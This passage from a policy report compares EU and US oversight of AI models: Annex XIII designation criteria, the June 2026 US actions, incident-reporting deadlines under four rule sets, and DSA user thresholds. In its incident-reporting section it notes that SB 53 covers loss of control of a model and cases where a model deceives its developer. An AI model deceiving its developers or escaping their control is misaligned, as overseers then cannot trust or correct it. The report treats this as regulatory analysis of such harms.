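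The Commission can also designate a model individually. Annex XIII of the AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists seven criteria for that decision. Five concern the model and its training, such as its size, data and test results. The other two concern reach:

- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
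- the number of registered end-users, for which the law gives no threshold.

A model that crosses 10,000 business users is presumed to meet one criterion, which the Commission weighs with the other six when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. The number of business users is a rough guide to reach. A bank with 50,000 employees could count as one registered business user, the same as a florist who works alone. Thousands of shops that use a model through another company's software might not be registered with the model's developer.

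The AI Act could be read either way on whether reach alone would justify a designation. Recital 111 states that a model should count as systemic if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, with reach as one way that the risk can affect the market. On that reading, a widely used model without high-impact capabilities would not qualify, but a model with them could qualify even if few people used it.

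Annex XIII also covers a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission's guidance says that these can be decisive when it considers designating a model that powers agents. This supports the rival explanation, since an agent that can run programs unsupervised may be subject to duties long before it has many users.

### The American actions of June 2026

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amounted to a licensing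 system in practice, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The government acted first on new models from Anthropic, although ChatGPT had at least 20 times as many users as Anthropic's Claude. It also restricted particular models but not older, more popular ones. If it had been responding to user numbers, it would probably have started with ChatGPT. These actions are therefore better evidence that capability matters than a statute that mentions both capability and reach.

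Oversight based on capability can also be very fast. The withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models took 19 days in total, while the Commission took 313 days to classify ChatGPT. But the American government gave companies no fixed threshold in advance, so developers would have struggled to predict which model would be next.

### Who has to report incidents

Four sets of rules require, or will soon require, AI companies to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the duty to report serious incidents applies to non-signatories too. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026.

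Article 73 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers uses such as recruitment, policing and medical devices. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, which both laws define mainly by the use of more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The Article 73 deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, and the other deadlines come from the code and the two state laws.

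| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | In use |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Little or no effect before December 2027 |
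| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Due to start in January 2027 |

A law with a shorter deadline can allow a later report, because the periods start at different moments. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, whereas California's 15 days begin when it discovers one. A company that investigated for three weeks before reaching a conclusion could report later under the New York law. All these deadlines are still shorter than the 29 days OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it.

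The rules differ even more in what counts as an incident. SB 53 covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers theft or loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify. Under the EU code, a single death can qualify if the model led to it, directly or indirectly.

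A narrow definition of an incident gives the authorities fewer reports to read and makes them less likely to overlook a disaster. But they may miss a pattern of smaller harms in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and growth in use matters most for harms of this kind.

None of the four sets of rules makes the duty to report depend on the number of users. California's law imposes extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York uses the same figure to define large developers. Revenue rises with use, but a company could earn $500 million by selling to a few hundred banks.

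The number of users still affects how much work these rules create. Suppose one user in ten million dies each year in circumstances that a developer would have to report under the EU code. The developer of a service with 185.6 million EU users would file about 19 reports a year, while the developer of a service with one million would file one every ten years. A rule based on incidents can therefore increase oversight as use grows, even without a user threshold, if the developer finds the incidents and recognises its model's part in them.

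### Why Article 73 has little effect yet

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the reporting duty as applying from 2 August 2026. But the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with the main requirements for them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows. Until those rules apply, there seem to be no high-risk systems whose providers would have to report. A compliance officer who checked only the date next to Article 73 could easily misunderstand the position.

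The Commission has nevertheless drafted guidance on reporting. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the examples suggest a broad scope. Companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, would have to report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73. This should save a power company from having to report the same blackout to two authorities, but it might leave neither authority with a complete list of AI failures.

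### The postponement of duties for business use

The EU changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Duties for AI in areas such as employment and law enforcement will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

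The delay also applies to deployers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. They will have to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, have competent people oversee it and monitor how it performs. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that they must keep logs for at least six months, tell affected workers, and inform the provider and the authorities of risks or incidents. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer that can't reach the provider within 24 hours must report in the provider's place, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

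These duties would help employers find errors that developers can't easily see, such as recruitment software wrongly rejecting qualified applicants. Employers would have six months of logs to examine, while developers typically keep API traffic for only 30 days. Employers will now not have these duties under the AI Act until the end of 2027, although EU data protection and discrimination laws still apply.

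The postponement is a serious problem for the idea that wider use leads to more oversight. The number of people using ChatGPT search in the EU rose 54% between the periods ending in September 2025 and September 2026. Businesses were also adopting AI, yet legislators gave them more time to start monitoring it.

The technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply were late, and the Commission argued that the high-risk rules should start once such support was available. A hospital, for example, could reasonably have objected to having to prove that its software met an unfinished standard. On this account, oversight was still needed as much as before, but the means of providing it were not ready.

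Growth in business use may also have created some of the resistance, because each company that adopts a high-risk system gains a reason to oppose costly duties. The Commission presented its proposal as a way to reduce compliance costs, and it extended some simplified rules to a further 8,250 mid-sized companies. People who use a chatbot at home don't pay comparable compliance costs when the EU regulates its maker, so they have less reason to object. This could help explain why the EU postponed duties for business use and imposed new ones on ChatGPT within five weeks of each other.

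FEDIL's *AI Act update* notes that, despite the amendment's delays, duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI began on 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and banned some additional uses of AI.

### The case for and against user thresholds

A user threshold's main advantage is that it concentrates expensive duties on companies that can afford them. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of the DSA's annual cost to a single large platform, ranging from $150 million (from the research centre of a technology industry association) to €260 million (from a German foundation). At €260 million, compliance would cost about €5.80 per EU user for a service with 45 million users, and €1.40 per user for a service the size of ChatGPT search. A start-up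 with a million users would pay €260 per user if its total costs were the same. Its costs would surely be lower, but perhaps not 45 times lower, so it could still pay more per user than the service with 45 million users.

User numbers are also easier to assess than capabilities. A company and a regulator can argue for months about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but they can quickly agree that 120 million users is above a threshold of 45 million. As the ChatGPT case shows, this works only if they agree on which service the number describes.

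The delay is a more damaging objection, because a chatbot's audience can grow much faster than a regulator can act. ChatGPT search went from a quarter of the EU threshold to well over twice that threshold in 11 months. Enforcement adds to the delay, since DSA investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027, it might not reach a decision until the second half of 2028, and by then ChatGPT could be a very different product.

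A threshold also misses small services that are unusually dangerous. Suppose a general chatbot with 185.6 million users causes one serious harm per million users each year, while a companion app with 500,000 users causes one per thousand. The chatbot would cause about 186 serious harms and the app 500, but only the chatbot would face the DSA's heaviest duties. An app that specialises in sexualised images of real people could do similar damage with far fewer users than the threshold of 45 million. When Grok produced large numbers of such images on X, the Commission could use its stronger powers partly because X was already a very large platform.

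Companies report their own user counts. OpenAI's average for the period ending in March 2025 was 8% below the threshold, and a company that close to it could postpone its duties by at least six months with a fairly small undercount. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and its later declarations were far above the threshold. But companies have some freedom in how they identify duplicate accounts or separate one feature from another. OpenAI warns readers not to rely on its EU figure for any purpose other than the DSA.

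The EU could make basic duties apply automatically once a company declares 45 million users, and let the Commission decide the correct category afterwards. It could also require more frequent user counts from fast-growing services. Neither change would help with a small but dangerous app, which would be covered only by duties that apply regardless of size. Incident reporting is a good candidate for such a duty because a company with no serious incidents would have little to report.
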